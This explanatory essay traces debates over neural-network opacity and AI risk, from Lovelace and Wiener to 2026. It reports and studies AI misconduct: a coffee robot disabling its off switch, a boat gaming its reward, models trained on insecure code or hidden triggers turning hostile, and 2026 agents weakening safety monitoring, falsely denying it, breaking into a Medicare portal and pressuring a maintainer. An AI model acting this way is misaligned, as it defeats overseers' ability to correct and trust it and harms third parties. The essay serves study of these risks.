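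      +----------------------|----------------------
        few weights     just enough to      many more
                        fit every example   than that
```

As a model gets more weights, its error on new cases first falls and then rises, peaking when it has just enough weights to fit every training example. Statistics textbooks usually ended the curve at this peak. If developers keep adding weights, the error falls again, often below its earlier low point.

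A simple calculation helps explain the second fall. Suppose every input is 1 or −1 and one training example is mislabelled by 1. If the model has one weight, fitting the wrong label moves that weight by 1, and every later prediction is off by 1. If it has 100 weights, training in small steps spreads the correction evenly, at 0.01 per weight. On the mislabelled example, the hundred changes add up to 1. On an unrelated example, some raise the answer and others lower it, so they mostly cancel and the typical error is about 0.1, even though the model has memorised the wrong label.

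This works because training finds small weights among all those that fit the data. Zhang and colleagues showed this in linear models, but warned that it doesn't explain why some network designs do better than others. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats the success of such flexible models as a puzzle. Researchers no longer take a large number of weights as a sign that a network will fail on new cases, but by new cases they mean more pictures of the same kind. The X-ray network that did much worse in Indiana would also have done well on new pictures from the familiar hospitals.

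### Why batch normalisation helps

Batch normalisation, the technique that Rahimi and Recht said they didn't understand, came with an explanation when Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google introduced it in 2015. During training, it rescales a unit's outputs across a batch of examples so that they have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For example, outputs of 10, 20 and 30 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Ioffe and Szegedy reported that, with it, one image network reached its previous accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps.

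Ioffe and Szegedy, who introduced batch normalisation in 2015, reasoned that each layer has to learn from inputs that keep shifting as the earlier layers change. They called this internal covariate shift and said that batch normalisation worked by reducing it. The explanation was easy to picture and the technique clearly worked, so people repeated the explanation when they described the technique.

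In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at MIT tested the explanation by reintroducing the drift. They added random noise right after the normalisation and changed the noise's average and spread at every step. This made the next layer's inputs less stable than in a network without batch normalisation. The noisy network still trained about as well as one with ordinary batch normalisation, and better than one without it.

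Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that the technique makes the loss smoother, so a program can take longer steps without overshooting. With a loss of 5*x*², for example, any step larger than 0.2 times the slope lands further from the minimum than it started. With the flatter loss 0.5*x*², the limit is 2 times the slope. This account has better evidence than the original, but researchers haven't agreed that it is a complete explanation. Most large language models use other kinds of normalisation, which don't depend on a batch of examples.

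Networks can also work without batch normalisation. When Zhang and colleagues removed it from their image network, the network still learned every training picture, and its accuracy on new pictures fell from 85.75 to 82 per cent. The engineers who adopted the technique were right that it helped, but its success was not evidence for the explanation given of why it helped.

### Alchemy and magic

In his 2017 talk comparing machine learning to alchemy, Rahimi used internal covariate shift as an example. He asked for a clear account of what it was and for evidence that batch normalisation reduced it. He granted that alchemists had made real discoveries, and he didn't mind if people built photo-sharing services on alchemy. But developers were now building systems for health care and public debate, and he wanted those to rest on verified knowledge.

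In his reply, LeCun gave examples of engineers who built things before theorists explained them, and he also cited the field's own past as a warning. He said that researchers had once abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, despite good evidence that they worked, because nobody could prove that training would find a good solution rather than get stuck in a local minimum.

LeCun was right that a missing theory is a poor reason to stop using a method that works. But Rahimi's complaint was about how far people should rely on such a method, and the history of the steam engine doesn't help much with that question, since many boilers exploded. An experiment answered his question about batch normalisation within months, and anyone with a few graphics chips could have run it in 2015.

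Deep learning still lacks a complete general theory. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) calls it the "most inscrutable" machine learning method, but argues that researchers are beginning to assemble a mechanics of how networks learn. Part of its evidence is that simple empirical laws often predict how well a network will do on new data.

Others objected mainly to how experts talked about the missing theory. In *Enchanted Determinism*, Campolo and Crawford (2020) collected examples from Pedro Domingos, who wrote in 2012 that successful machine learning took a good deal of "black art", François Chollet of Google, who complained of "folklore and magic spells", and Stuart Russell, who said that deep learning was, to a large extent, "still a kind of magic". Campolo and Crawford argue that such talk presents the systems as predicting with superhuman accuracy in ways nobody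 can explain. They call this combination enchanted determinism, and they say it discourages people from questioning a prediction and excuses the system's makers when the prediction does harm.

Their best example is a 2018 study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, who used a neural network to guess people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. They reported that it was right for 81 per cent of the men and 71 per cent of the women, compared with 61 and 54 per cent for human judges. They couldn't say what it had picked up on, but suggested the result was consistent with a theory about prenatal hormones. It might equally have relied on grooming or camera angles, much as the X-ray network relied on the hospital. The accuracy figures made a speculative explanation look better supported than it was.

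The charge is less fair to the experts they quote, because neither Chollet nor Russell was refusing to explain anything. Chollet was criticising the magic spells, and Russell admitted ignorance but said some theoretical understanding was beginning to arrive.

Campolo and Crawford make their own mistake in trying to demystify AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. They write that it analysed "every possible move". Go has far too many possible games for that, so AlphaGo used neural networks to choose a small number of promising moves to examine. Its designers could describe this procedure exactly, but couldn't have said in ordinary terms why the networks favoured a particular move. Someone who thinks AlphaGo won by checking everything will also underestimate how well its approach might work on problems where checking everything is impossible.

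### When neural networks looked like a dead end

Doubts about training neural networks mattered to the debate about AI risk because they supported an argument that the danger was remote. According to this argument, only a very capable AI could escape human control, neural networks would never be very capable, and no other kind of AI was close. The argument fails without the last premise, because someone who expected another kind of AI to succeed would still have reason to worry.

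Some programmers still thought neural networks were inferior well after 2012. In *The Believers* (2015), a discussion on the technology news site Slashdot, one user wrote that, the last time they had looked, other algorithms could do everything neural networks did, but more efficiently. Another asked whether that had been a long time ago, and pointed to the teams at Google and Facebook. A third explained that people used to consider training networks with many layers almost impossible. In the same thread, a user who had been astonished by Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, wrote that a future like that of Skynet, the hostile AI in the Terminator films, was "no longer purely fiction". This is only one comment, and Watson wasn't mainly a neural network, but it shows someone taking the danger more seriously after seeing what a machine could do.

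The essayist Gwern recalled in 2023 that neural networks had seemed unimpressive in 2008. Gwern already thought they must be able to produce general intelligence, because human brains are neural networks, but this reasoning didn't indicate when they would. Even Jürgen Schmidhuber, who promoted his own laboratory's work enthusiastically, had little better to show than wins in handwritten-digit recognition contests. According to Gwern, almost everyone except Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, misjudged the prospects of neural networks and the timing of their progress.

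People recalling a view fifteen years later may exaggerate how widely it was held. One LessWrong reader answered Gwern by recalling a 2007 lecture in which Hinton showed a network that learned to recognise digits mostly from unlabelled examples. The reader said it had felt like the first real leap in decades. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, had predicted in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that machines would match humans in about 40 years, mainly because he expected computers to keep getting faster.

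Yudkowsky's writing at the time fits Gwern's account of the mood, but he didn't conclude that the danger was therefore remote. In 2007 he mocked neural networks as an idea that outsiders had been calling revolutionary for three decades, with "still no general intelligence" to show for it. In 2008 he repeated that they had been failing for 30 years, though he added that this alone didn't justify any particular conclusion. In a book chapter published that year, he described a "nightmare scenario" in which people had powerful, mature AI techniques that could produce a dangerous AI but not a safe one. He included neural networks among his examples of such techniques because they were opaque. He doubted that neural networks would lead to general intelligence, but he still worried about AI because he expected that some other design could succeed.

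Legg expected much faster progress. At the end of 2011, he wrote on his blog that he was leaving his forecast for human-level AI unchanged, with 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the average. Earlier that year, he had told an interviewer for LessWrong that AI was his number one risk for the century. Gwern thinks Legg's timing was good, but partly for the wrong reasons. Legg had relied on trends in computing power, which held up, and on discoveries in neuroscience, which contributed little to today's language models. Many people have forecast when human-level AI would arrive, and some were bound to look prescient, so Legg's success is only modest evidence that his method was sound.

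As of December 2026, neural networks often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In November, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The strongest systems are still neural networks trained by backpropagation, the method Hinton once thought wasn't worth trying. Anyone who dismissed the danger in 2008 because networks could do little more than read handwriting would now need a different reason, such as believing that capable networks will be easy to control.

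## The claim that a program does only what it is programmed to do

Someone who accepts that neural networks can be very capable may still expect people to keep control of them, on the grounds that a program does only what its programmers tell it to do. The argument usually has four steps:

1. A computer does nothing except carry out its instructions.
2. People write the instructions.
3. So a machine can't want anything that nobody put there.
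4. If something goes wrong anyway, people can switch it off.

For a payroll program, all four are more or less true. For a neural network, the first and second steps are both true only if "instructions" changes meaning between them.

### Lovelace's engine and Turing's reply

The claim goes back to Ada Lovelace, who in 1843 published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". She wanted to guard against exaggerating the engine's powers, because she thought people tend to overrate a remarkable new thing and then undervalue it once they are disappointed.

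Lovelace thought the people giving the engine its orders had to know which operations it should perform, but she didn't think they would know the results. In one of her examples, eliminating nine unknowns from ten equations takes 330 rounds of the same three operations, all of which could be directed by three punched cards used repeatedly. Someone who had read the three cards would still have to run the engine to get the answer.

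In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing replied to what he called "Lady Lovelace's Objection". He said that machines frequently surprised him, often because he had done his own calculations in a hurry. He thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to assume that anyone who knows a fact also knows all its consequences. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-digit number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to predict its next answer from the earlier ones.

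Turing had written that program himself, and he thought Lovelace's claim looked much stranger when applied to a machine that learns. He proposed building a simple "child machine" and teaching it, partly by reward and punishment. A punishment would make the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward would make it more likely to. Its teacher, he wrote, "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", although the teacher might still predict its behaviour to some extent.

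Turing also explained how learning can change a machine's rules if those rules already describe completely how it will react to anything. He said that the rules that change are less important ones, valid only for a time, and suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. In the two-weight spam filter described at the start, the programmer wrote the training rule, which is like the constitution. Training, not the programmer, set the weights 0.18 and −0.06, which are like laws passed under it.

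The argument shifts between two meanings of "instructions". If the instructions include the weights, the computer carries them out and does nothing else, but people didn't write the weights. If the instructions are only the code that people wrote, they don't determine whether a message goes to the spam folder. Neither meaning makes both of the first two steps true, so the third doesn't follow.

A defender of the claim can reply that people also chose the training data, so everything in the weights ultimately came from them. Burck wrote in *Will the Computer Outwit Man* (Fortune, 1964) that a computer's conclusions are the logical consequences of "the data and program fed into it", which is also true of a modern language model. But people can supply data without knowing everything it contains. The chest X-rays that the hospitals supplied also contained a clue about which hospital each patient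 had attended, and the network used it.

### Wiener, Samuel and a program that played draughts

In a 1949 passage quoted by Vice, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that every degree of independence people give a learning machine is a degree of possible defiance. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in the journal Science, Wiener (1960) complained that people believed nothing comes out of a machine that nobody put in, concluded that machines must always remain under human control, and so "pooh-poohed the dangers".

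His main example was a checkers program at IBM. A simple checkers program gives fixed weights to factors such as pieces captured and freedom to move, then chooses the move with the highest total. The learning version periodically reviewed the record of past games and worked out which weights best matched the wins. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat its programmer, who had chosen which factors it weighed but not the final weights or the tactics that followed from them.

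Wiener thought an off switch might not help with a fast machine because "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum production. The owner could turn it off at any time, but might go bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's draughts program, disagreed in Science that September. *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, on the website Today in Science History, reproduces part of his reply. He wrote that a machine has no will and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified. He argued that anyone who thought otherwise believed either in magic or that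 human will is an illusion.

Samuel knew the program far better than Wiener did, but in his reply he conceded most of what Wiener's argument required. If the bottle factory orders another thousand tonnes of sand, it is acting on a subsidiary intention derived by clear rules from the owner's request, but the owner still goes bankrupt. A machine also doesn't need magic to have a goal. Pinker credits Wiener with explaining purposes and goals in terms of feedback and control. In this modest sense, a heating system has a goal if it compares a room's temperature with a target and acts to reduce the difference.

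Other computing writers also rejected the saying. A passage in Creative Computing (1977), an anthology from a magazine for computer hobbyists, says it is wrong to conclude that a programmer can accurately predict what a program will do.

### Programmers argue about it in 2014 and 2015

When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Musk's warnings reached programmers' forums, people on both sides of the debate claimed that knowledge of programming supported their view. On 28 October 2014, a contributor to OSNews (2014), a site about operating systems, posted one of Musk's warnings. The contributor, who had worked on AI 20 years earlier, added that only a sentient machine could be evil and that anything else "would just be software bugs". One reader replied, "If you knew programming, you would certainly agree", and argued that any evil in an AI comes from its designer. Another answered that anyone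 who knew programming would know that "not all algorithms are something you can control", and gave neural networks as an example. A third, who had also worked on AI, thought the need for great care was obvious to anyone who understood neural networks.

The first two readers may have had different kinds of programs in mind. Most working programmers in 2014 wrote every rule their software followed, and they had learned from experience that when it misbehaved, somebody had made a mistake in the code. That lesson was sound for the software they wrote, but it didn't apply to weights set by training.

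The remark about software bugs also implies that a program can follow its code exactly and still not do what the programmer meant. So even for ordinary software, "it does only what it is programmed to do" doesn't mean "it does only what we want". In a January 2015 Slashdot discussion of *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing AI* (malachiorion, 2015), one user wrote that bad code can make a car accelerate out of control, and that a military robot with a similar fault would be worse.

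Another user in that discussion argued that any destruction an AI caused would be due only to "the malice/incompetence of the developer", and asked whether you would blame the bridge or the engineer if a badly designed bridge collapsed. Someone answered that a machine can do harm without malice and that "indifference is more dangerous". The comparison shows who is to blame, but knowing that doesn't make the bridge safer. If nobody yet knows how to build a certain kind of AI safely, every developer is incompetent in the relevant sense, and the comparison becomes a reason to worry.

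On 16 September 2014, a month before the OSNews exchange, MetaFilter users debated the book in *Artificial Intelligence as an existential threat* (2014). The user serif pointed out that chess software had become better than any human player without killing anyone or copying itself, "because it was only designed to play chess". Serif said there might be a problem if somebody spent billions on software designed "to act like a movie villain", but that nobody makes software like that. Another user replied that the American, Russian and Chinese militaries routinely behave like film villains and want to automate as much as they can.

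Two minutes before serif's comment, someone else posted a description of the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which destroys people in the process, without anyone having designed it to be malicious. Another sceptic in the thread did not share serif's confidence and thought it was far too early to assume that people would have "fine tuned control of an AI's goals".

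The user saulgoodman told serif that chess programs only apply rules that people have already worked out. That was a fair description of much chess software at the time, but not of all game-playing programs. A commenter on OSNews cited TD-Gammon, which learned backgammon by playing against itself and found strategies that experts hadn't known. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess the same way, starting with only the rules.

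Some engineers thought that developers could choose whether an AI had a mind of its own. In *Oxford professor thinks artificial intelligence will destroy us all*, a thread on a forum for users of Parallax microcontrollers, Czapala (2014) linked to an interview with Bostrom. On 19 August, the member mklrobo described a home-made system of small cooperating programs with built-in inhibitors based on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The system was "definitely NOT self aware", mklrobo wrote, "and I would not program it that way". Another member, potatohead, thought that a general AI would not have its behaviour programmed in at all. If people could program it in, they would have built a restricted system useful only in certain areas.

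If potatohead was right, a system whose every behaviour is programmed is safe partly because it is limited, and we can infer little from its safety about the safety of a general system. Commercial pressure has since favoured general systems. Companies sell language models because customers can ask them for things that no programmer listed.

The same belief could also make people more worried. In Slashdot's *Answering Elon Musk On the Dangers of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a commenter saw danger in the obedience of autonomous weapons, writing that soldiers are notorious for obeying orders, but "computers really do unquestioningly follow orders". The commenter asked readers to imagine a hacker, or worse, a politician, in control of an army of robots.

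### "It's just statistics" and "no drive to dominate"

The OSNews user cfgr, who had written machine learning software at university, said that modern AI is "statistics rather than logics", and thought this made it a black box. People also use the phrase to dismiss the danger, reasoning that a program that only calculates probabilities can't want anything and so can't do much harm.

Dismissing a program as "just statistics" confuses how it acquired its behaviour with what that behaviour can do. The learning version of IBM's draughts program was also statistical, since it looked for the weights that best matched past wins, and it still beat its opponents.

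A better argument is about where motives come from. Ryan Calo, a law professor, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2017) that there was no reason to think a superintelligent system would be bent on world domination unless someone had programmed it to be. He quoted Yann LeCun's quip that computers don't have testosterone. A reader on OSNews had explained the reasoning in 2014, arguing that evolution gave people an urge to conquer because their ancestors competed for food and mates. AIs have no such ancestors, the reader argued, so they would share human drives only if "we deliberately designed them that way".

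This is a good reply to stories in which a machine becomes conscious and resents its makers. But the same reader added that if AIs emerged from generations of self-modifying code, people would have "very little input into their final design". Language models have also acquired a great deal from humanity that nobody designed in, because they learn from text by people who have ambitions, grudges and a fear of death. A model that can predict what a jealous character will say next has learned something about jealousy. That doesn't make it jealous, but developers can't rule out a human-like motive just because nobody wrote code for one.

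### Why a machine might avoid the off switch

cfgr, who also called modern AI a black box, wrote on OSNews, "If anything, just pull the plug", and doubted that anyone would connect critical systems to an AI that nobody could control, predict or reliably test. For cfgr, the opacity of AI was reassuring because it made people less likely to trust it with anything important.

The usual reply to both cfgr and LeCun is that a machine can have a reason to avoid being switched off without any drive to survive. As Bostrom argued, staying on is an intermediate aim, or instrumental goal, that serves many different goals. Stuart Russell's well-known example is a robot that has to fetch coffee. Suppose it scores 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. It could disable the switch first, but that would carry a 2 per cent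 chance of spilling the coffee.

Leave the switch alone: 0.90 expected score

Disable the switch: 0.98 expected score

A program that chooses the plan with the higher score will disable the switch, even though nobody programmed it to want to survive. Samuel would have called this a subsidiary intention.

One of several sceptical answers is that people who make this argument often assume a motive without saying so. When a Slashdot user imagined a newly conscious AI hiding from violent humans, another objected, "You've assumed the superhuman AI has a motive", namely its own survival. This second user joked that a helpful AI would be more likely to exterminate humanity efficiently and then turn itself off to save energy. The objection is right about that story, in which the AI sought to survive for no further purpose, but the coffee robot would try to stay on only so that it could get the coffee.

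Another answer is that the robot has to know about the switch and be able to reach it. In October 2013, MIRI's staff debated the institute's strategy with three outsiders, including Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral biophysicist at Stanford, and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science there. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) contains the transcript, which MIRI (2014) says was edited and paraphrased before publication. In it, Steinhardt says that nobody expects the chess computer Deep Blue to build an army of tiny robots. Yudkowsky agrees, and explains that Deep Blue reasons only about the chessboard and isn't powerful enough to go beyond it.

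This explains why serif was right about chess software, and why the example doesn't extend far beyond it. A chess program can't plan around an off switch because it models only the chessboard. A language model is trained on text that includes discussion of off switches, and an agent built on one may be able to use the computer it runs on.

Amodei doubted in that conversation that an AI would be dangerous just because it contained parts nobody understood. He could imagine a system that weighs alternatives internally but, at the top level, does little more than print an answer. As long as people are only asking it questions, he said, "we always have the ability to just shut it off". Yudkowsky replied with a scenario in which someone asks the system what will happen if they shut it off, and it answers that tiny robots will consume the earth in 19 years. Amodei said they should still shut it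 off unless they had very high confidence in its concepts, values and honesty.

That is sensible advice, but it makes the switch depend on a person's judgement. If the system has a reason to stay on, the easiest way may be to persuade the person not to press the switch. Yudkowsky compared preventing this to a game of whack-a-mole, in which designers block one instrumental goal and another appears. He thought a question-answering system without goals might take 50 years longer to develop than an AI with the right goals, but he didn't call it impossible. Amodei concluded that they disagreed only about how hard such a system would be to build.

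On that point Amodei now looks closer to the truth. By the early 2020s companies had built chatbots that answered questions on almost any subject, although nobody had worked out how to give an AI the right goals. Yudkowsky was talking about much more powerful systems, so the chatbots don't fully refute him. Companies also gave the models web browsers, email accounts and permission to run code, so the question-answering design offered less protection. cfgr's prediction that people wouldn't connect important things to an AI they couldn't predict also held up poorly.

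Amodei also suggested that an AI with badly flawed goals might have a badly flawed picture of the world, and would fail before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky answered that "reality bites back" against false beliefs but not against goals. If a robot thinks things fall upwards, it will soon break something, and it or its builders can correct the belief. But a robot that cares only about paperclips can be right about everything else, so nothing that happens to it will show it that it has made a mistake.

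Researchers have also tried to design machines that have a reason to leave the switch alone. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, proposed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) that the machine should be unsure what people want. Suppose it thinks an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. If it disables the switch and acts, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2. If it leaves the switch alone and the owner stops it whenever the action would do harm, the expected value is 0.6 × 10, or 6, so the machine does better by letting the owner decide.

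The result depends on the machine's doubt about whether the action is good. If the machine becomes certain that it is, the switch is no longer useful to it, and an owner who might press the switch by mistake is an obstacle. The result also assumes that developers can give a machine this kind of uncertainty about its goals, which is hard with a neural network, whose goals, if it has any, come from training.

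### A boat that never finished its race

In 2016 Amodei, by then at OpenAI, and Jack Clark published *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*, which describes one of the best-known cases of a program earning reward without doing what its makers wanted. Researchers had trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a video game in which boats race around a course. Human players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it, and the researchers used those points as the agent's reward.

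The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly hit three targets, timing each turn to reach them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course. It still scored, on average, about 20 per cent higher than human players.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that finishing the race takes 60 seconds and earns 200 points, from 20 targets worth 10 points each. If the three targets in the lagoon reappear every 6 seconds, circling earns 30 points each time, or 300 in 60 seconds, and the boat can keep circling after the others have finished. Training strengthens whatever comes before a reward, much as Turing had described in 1950, so it led the boat to circle.

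People chose the reward and the agent maximised it, so the boat can be said to have done only what it was programmed to do. But that claim was supposed to be reassuring, and here it is not, because nobody wrote "drive in circles" or wanted the boat to do it, and its makers learned about it by watching. The agent that ran past the coin failed differently, because its reward was correct. The boat's behaviour was harmless, and the agent showed no sign of pursuing anything outside the game. The researchers could easily see that they should stop it, and could do so whenever they liked.

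### Insecure code and hostile answers

People can at least trace the boat's behaviour to a mistake in the reward. The results in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues, are harder to trace to anything people put in. The researchers took GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI had already trained to be helpful and harmless, and trained it further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning the hole. The examples contained nothing about power, violence or the future of humanity.

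The researchers then asked the model questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Its answers included dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. About 20 per cent of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, meaning hostile or harmful like these, as were about 6 per cent of its answers to a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions.

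The researchers also trained another copy of the model on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That model gave almost no misaligned answers, so the insecure code wasn't enough to cause the change. The first model seems to have learned something from the assistant deceiving the user, and then applied it far outside programming.

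The researchers also trained models to write insecure code only when the request contained a particular trigger phrase. These models gave misaligned answers to the selected questions about half the time when the phrase was present, and less than 0.1 per cent of the time when it was absent. Someone who tested such a model without knowing the phrase would probably have judged it safe.

This refutes the idea that a trained model can acquire a hostile manner only if somebody builds one in. The researchers put bad code in the training data, but no programmer could have found the views about enslaving humans by reading the training program or the 6,000 examples. The result is much weaker evidence about lasting goals. The models produced text in reply to questions, most of the replies were ordinary, and saying that AI should rule isn't the same as working towards it. The change could also be quite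 shallow. In June 2025 OpenAI's researchers reported that training on about 120 examples of good code was enough to return an affected model to normal.

### What AI agents did in 2026

In 2026, AI agents did things on real computer systems that their developers hadn't intended. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, Fortune reported. In one, an agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In two others, which ABC News described that month, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that the agents might simply have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

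Anthropic reported similar behaviour in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). Its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. In a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, another Claude model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. The testers had given the model internet access and turned off its safeguards against hacking, so the test doesn't show how often customers would see such behaviour.

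No programmer wrote instructions for any of this, and the companies plainly didn't want it. In most of these cases, though, the agent seems to have been trying to complete an assigned task, and to have treated a rule or another person's interests as an obstacle. That fits the coffee robot better than it fits a machine with its own plan. To show that a model had a lasting hostile goal, researchers would need to find it pursuing the same unwanted end across unrelated tasks, including some where doing so made it less successful. When the institute repeated its test, the model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real and unconnected person, although it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. That is worrying, but indifference would explain it as well as hostility would.

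The incidents also bear on the fourth step of the argument, because people could have switched these agents off at any time but in several cases didn't know they had a reason to. The Medicare break-in happened in June, and the Australian government didn't hear of it until September. In July another Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and nobody detected and reported it for two months.

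## Did beliefs about opacity change how seriously people took AI risk?

People who agreed that neural networks are black boxes could still disagree about the danger. Some feared networks because nobody understood them. Some thought nobody would ever trust a black box with anything important, while others thought the opacity hardly mattered because AI is only a tool. Some people felt safe because they believed that the makers of networks understood them perfectly well. The number of people who said "black box" is therefore a poor guide to how many were worried, or why.

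### Four conclusions and their weak points

Amodei's 2025 essay and Yudkowsky's "nightmare scenario" of 2008 both connect opacity with danger. Opacity keeps people from ruling out a catastrophe, but it gives them little reason to expect one unless the system is also very capable and likely to aim at something they don't want. People often leave out these conditions and shorten the argument to "nobody understands it, so it is dangerous". A network that sorts holiday photographs may be completely unreadable, but the worst it can do is sort them badly. Opacity isn't necessary for the danger either. Luke Muehlhauser's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014) sets out the standard case for concern without mentioning black boxes. It argues that a very capable AI would use all available resources to pursue its goals, and might wipe out humanity as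 a side effect. A machine with a perfectly readable goal could do that too, if its owners read the goal and saw nothing wrong with it.

The OSNews user cfgr reasoned the other way, that people wouldn't connect critical systems to an AI they couldn't predict. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) reports a similar argument about ethics from Davood, an AI professional interviewed in 2023, who said that if a model wasn't trustworthy, "Nobody's going to basically use it". This reasoning assumes that buyers avoid what they can't check. The insurance company that chose readable rules did, but other companies gave language models email accounts. In another version, an opaque network will never become generally intelligent, because nobody can build intelligence without understanding it. The success of language models has made that premise look very weak.

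Some of the people Anthis and colleagues interviewed held developers responsible for AI's effects on society because they thought only developers know how the system works. Divya, for instance, said in 2021 that only people who knew how the data reached the model could "obliterate" its biases. Someone who believes this could easily conclude that developers can keep any network under control. But knowing how they trained a network doesn't tell developers what it will do. The developers who trained the boat that circled in a lagoon, for example, didn't expect it to do that. Pope and Belrose avoid this weakness by arguing that developers can control a network without understanding it.

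Sergio, another participant, dismissed talk of AI coworkers as marketing and said, "to me, it's still a tool". Someone with this view can accept that nobody understands the tool and still consider it no worse than other software, since a tool does nothing until a person uses it. But a programmer can make a model that only answers questions part of an agent, without changing the model, by writing a short loop that carries out each suggestion and prompts the model for the next one. A tool with no aims of its own can also do enormous harm when someone uses it for theirs. Raymond imagined what a malicious and inventive person could do with current tools, worried that AI might remain an obedient tool, and wanted one able to refuse: "You really need something that can say, 'No, I'm not doing that'".

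People drew such different conclusions from opacity that its influence would be easy to miss. Suppose 100 people each put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent and then learn that neural networks are opaque. Half decide that this is dangerous and raise their estimate to 15 per cent, while the other half decide that nobody will rely on such systems and lower theirs to 5 per cent. Every estimate has changed, but the average is still 10 per cent, so a researcher who compared only the averages would conclude that opacity made no difference.

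### Who counted as a real AI researcher?

Some computer scientists feared AI when people still wrote most AI programs by hand. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) quotes his brief account. Of those who answered a question about machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half thought the risk negligible, and most of the rest thought it substantial. The opacity of neural networks was probably not the main reason some saw a substantial risk.

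Müller and Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013, partly for Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. They invited 549 people, and 170 replied. They asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and to divide 100 per cent probability among five outcomes for humanity, the worst being "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

| Group | Replies | Average probability of existential catastrophe |
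|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 18% |
| Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 8% |

The general-intelligence group was the most worried of the four. A simpler explanation than technical ignorance is that people who attend a conference on general AI already take the idea seriously. Müller and Bostrom call the conference groups "theoretical" and the Greek researchers and most-cited authors "technical", but they also say that the vast majority of the general-intelligence group did technical work. One of that group's two events was about the risks of general AI. Müller and Bostrom had hosted both events, which may also be why so many participants replied.

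Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, and let people choose several from a list of 17 answers. About 40 per cent chose neural networks and 21 per cent chose logic-based systems. They found no relevant correlation between these choices and people's later predictions. This seems to be the closest anyone came in those years to testing whether beliefs about networks affected forecasts, but it is weak evidence about opacity, because a person can expect networks to succeed without having any view on whether they are opaque. The paper also gives no figures for the correlations.

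Across all the replies, the average probability of an existential catastrophe was 18 per cent. Some readers mistook this main result for a proportion of experts, as in the headline of Sophos' *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an existential threat* (2015). The average would be 18 per cent if everybody answered 18 per cent, but also if 18 people in 100 were certain of catastrophe and the other 82 saw no risk.

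By 2015 people were arguing in public about what "real" AI researchers thought. After Bill Gates expressed concern that January, Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) concluded from interviews with Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and the founders of Vicarious, a start-up that Elon Musk had invested in, that "genuine A.I. researchers" were not worried about superintelligence taking them by surprise. In May the technologist Ramez Naam pointed out in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) that Musk, Gates and Stephen Hawking weren't AI researchers. Naam quoted Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, who said that the popular dystopian vision was wrong because "it equates intelligence with autonomy".

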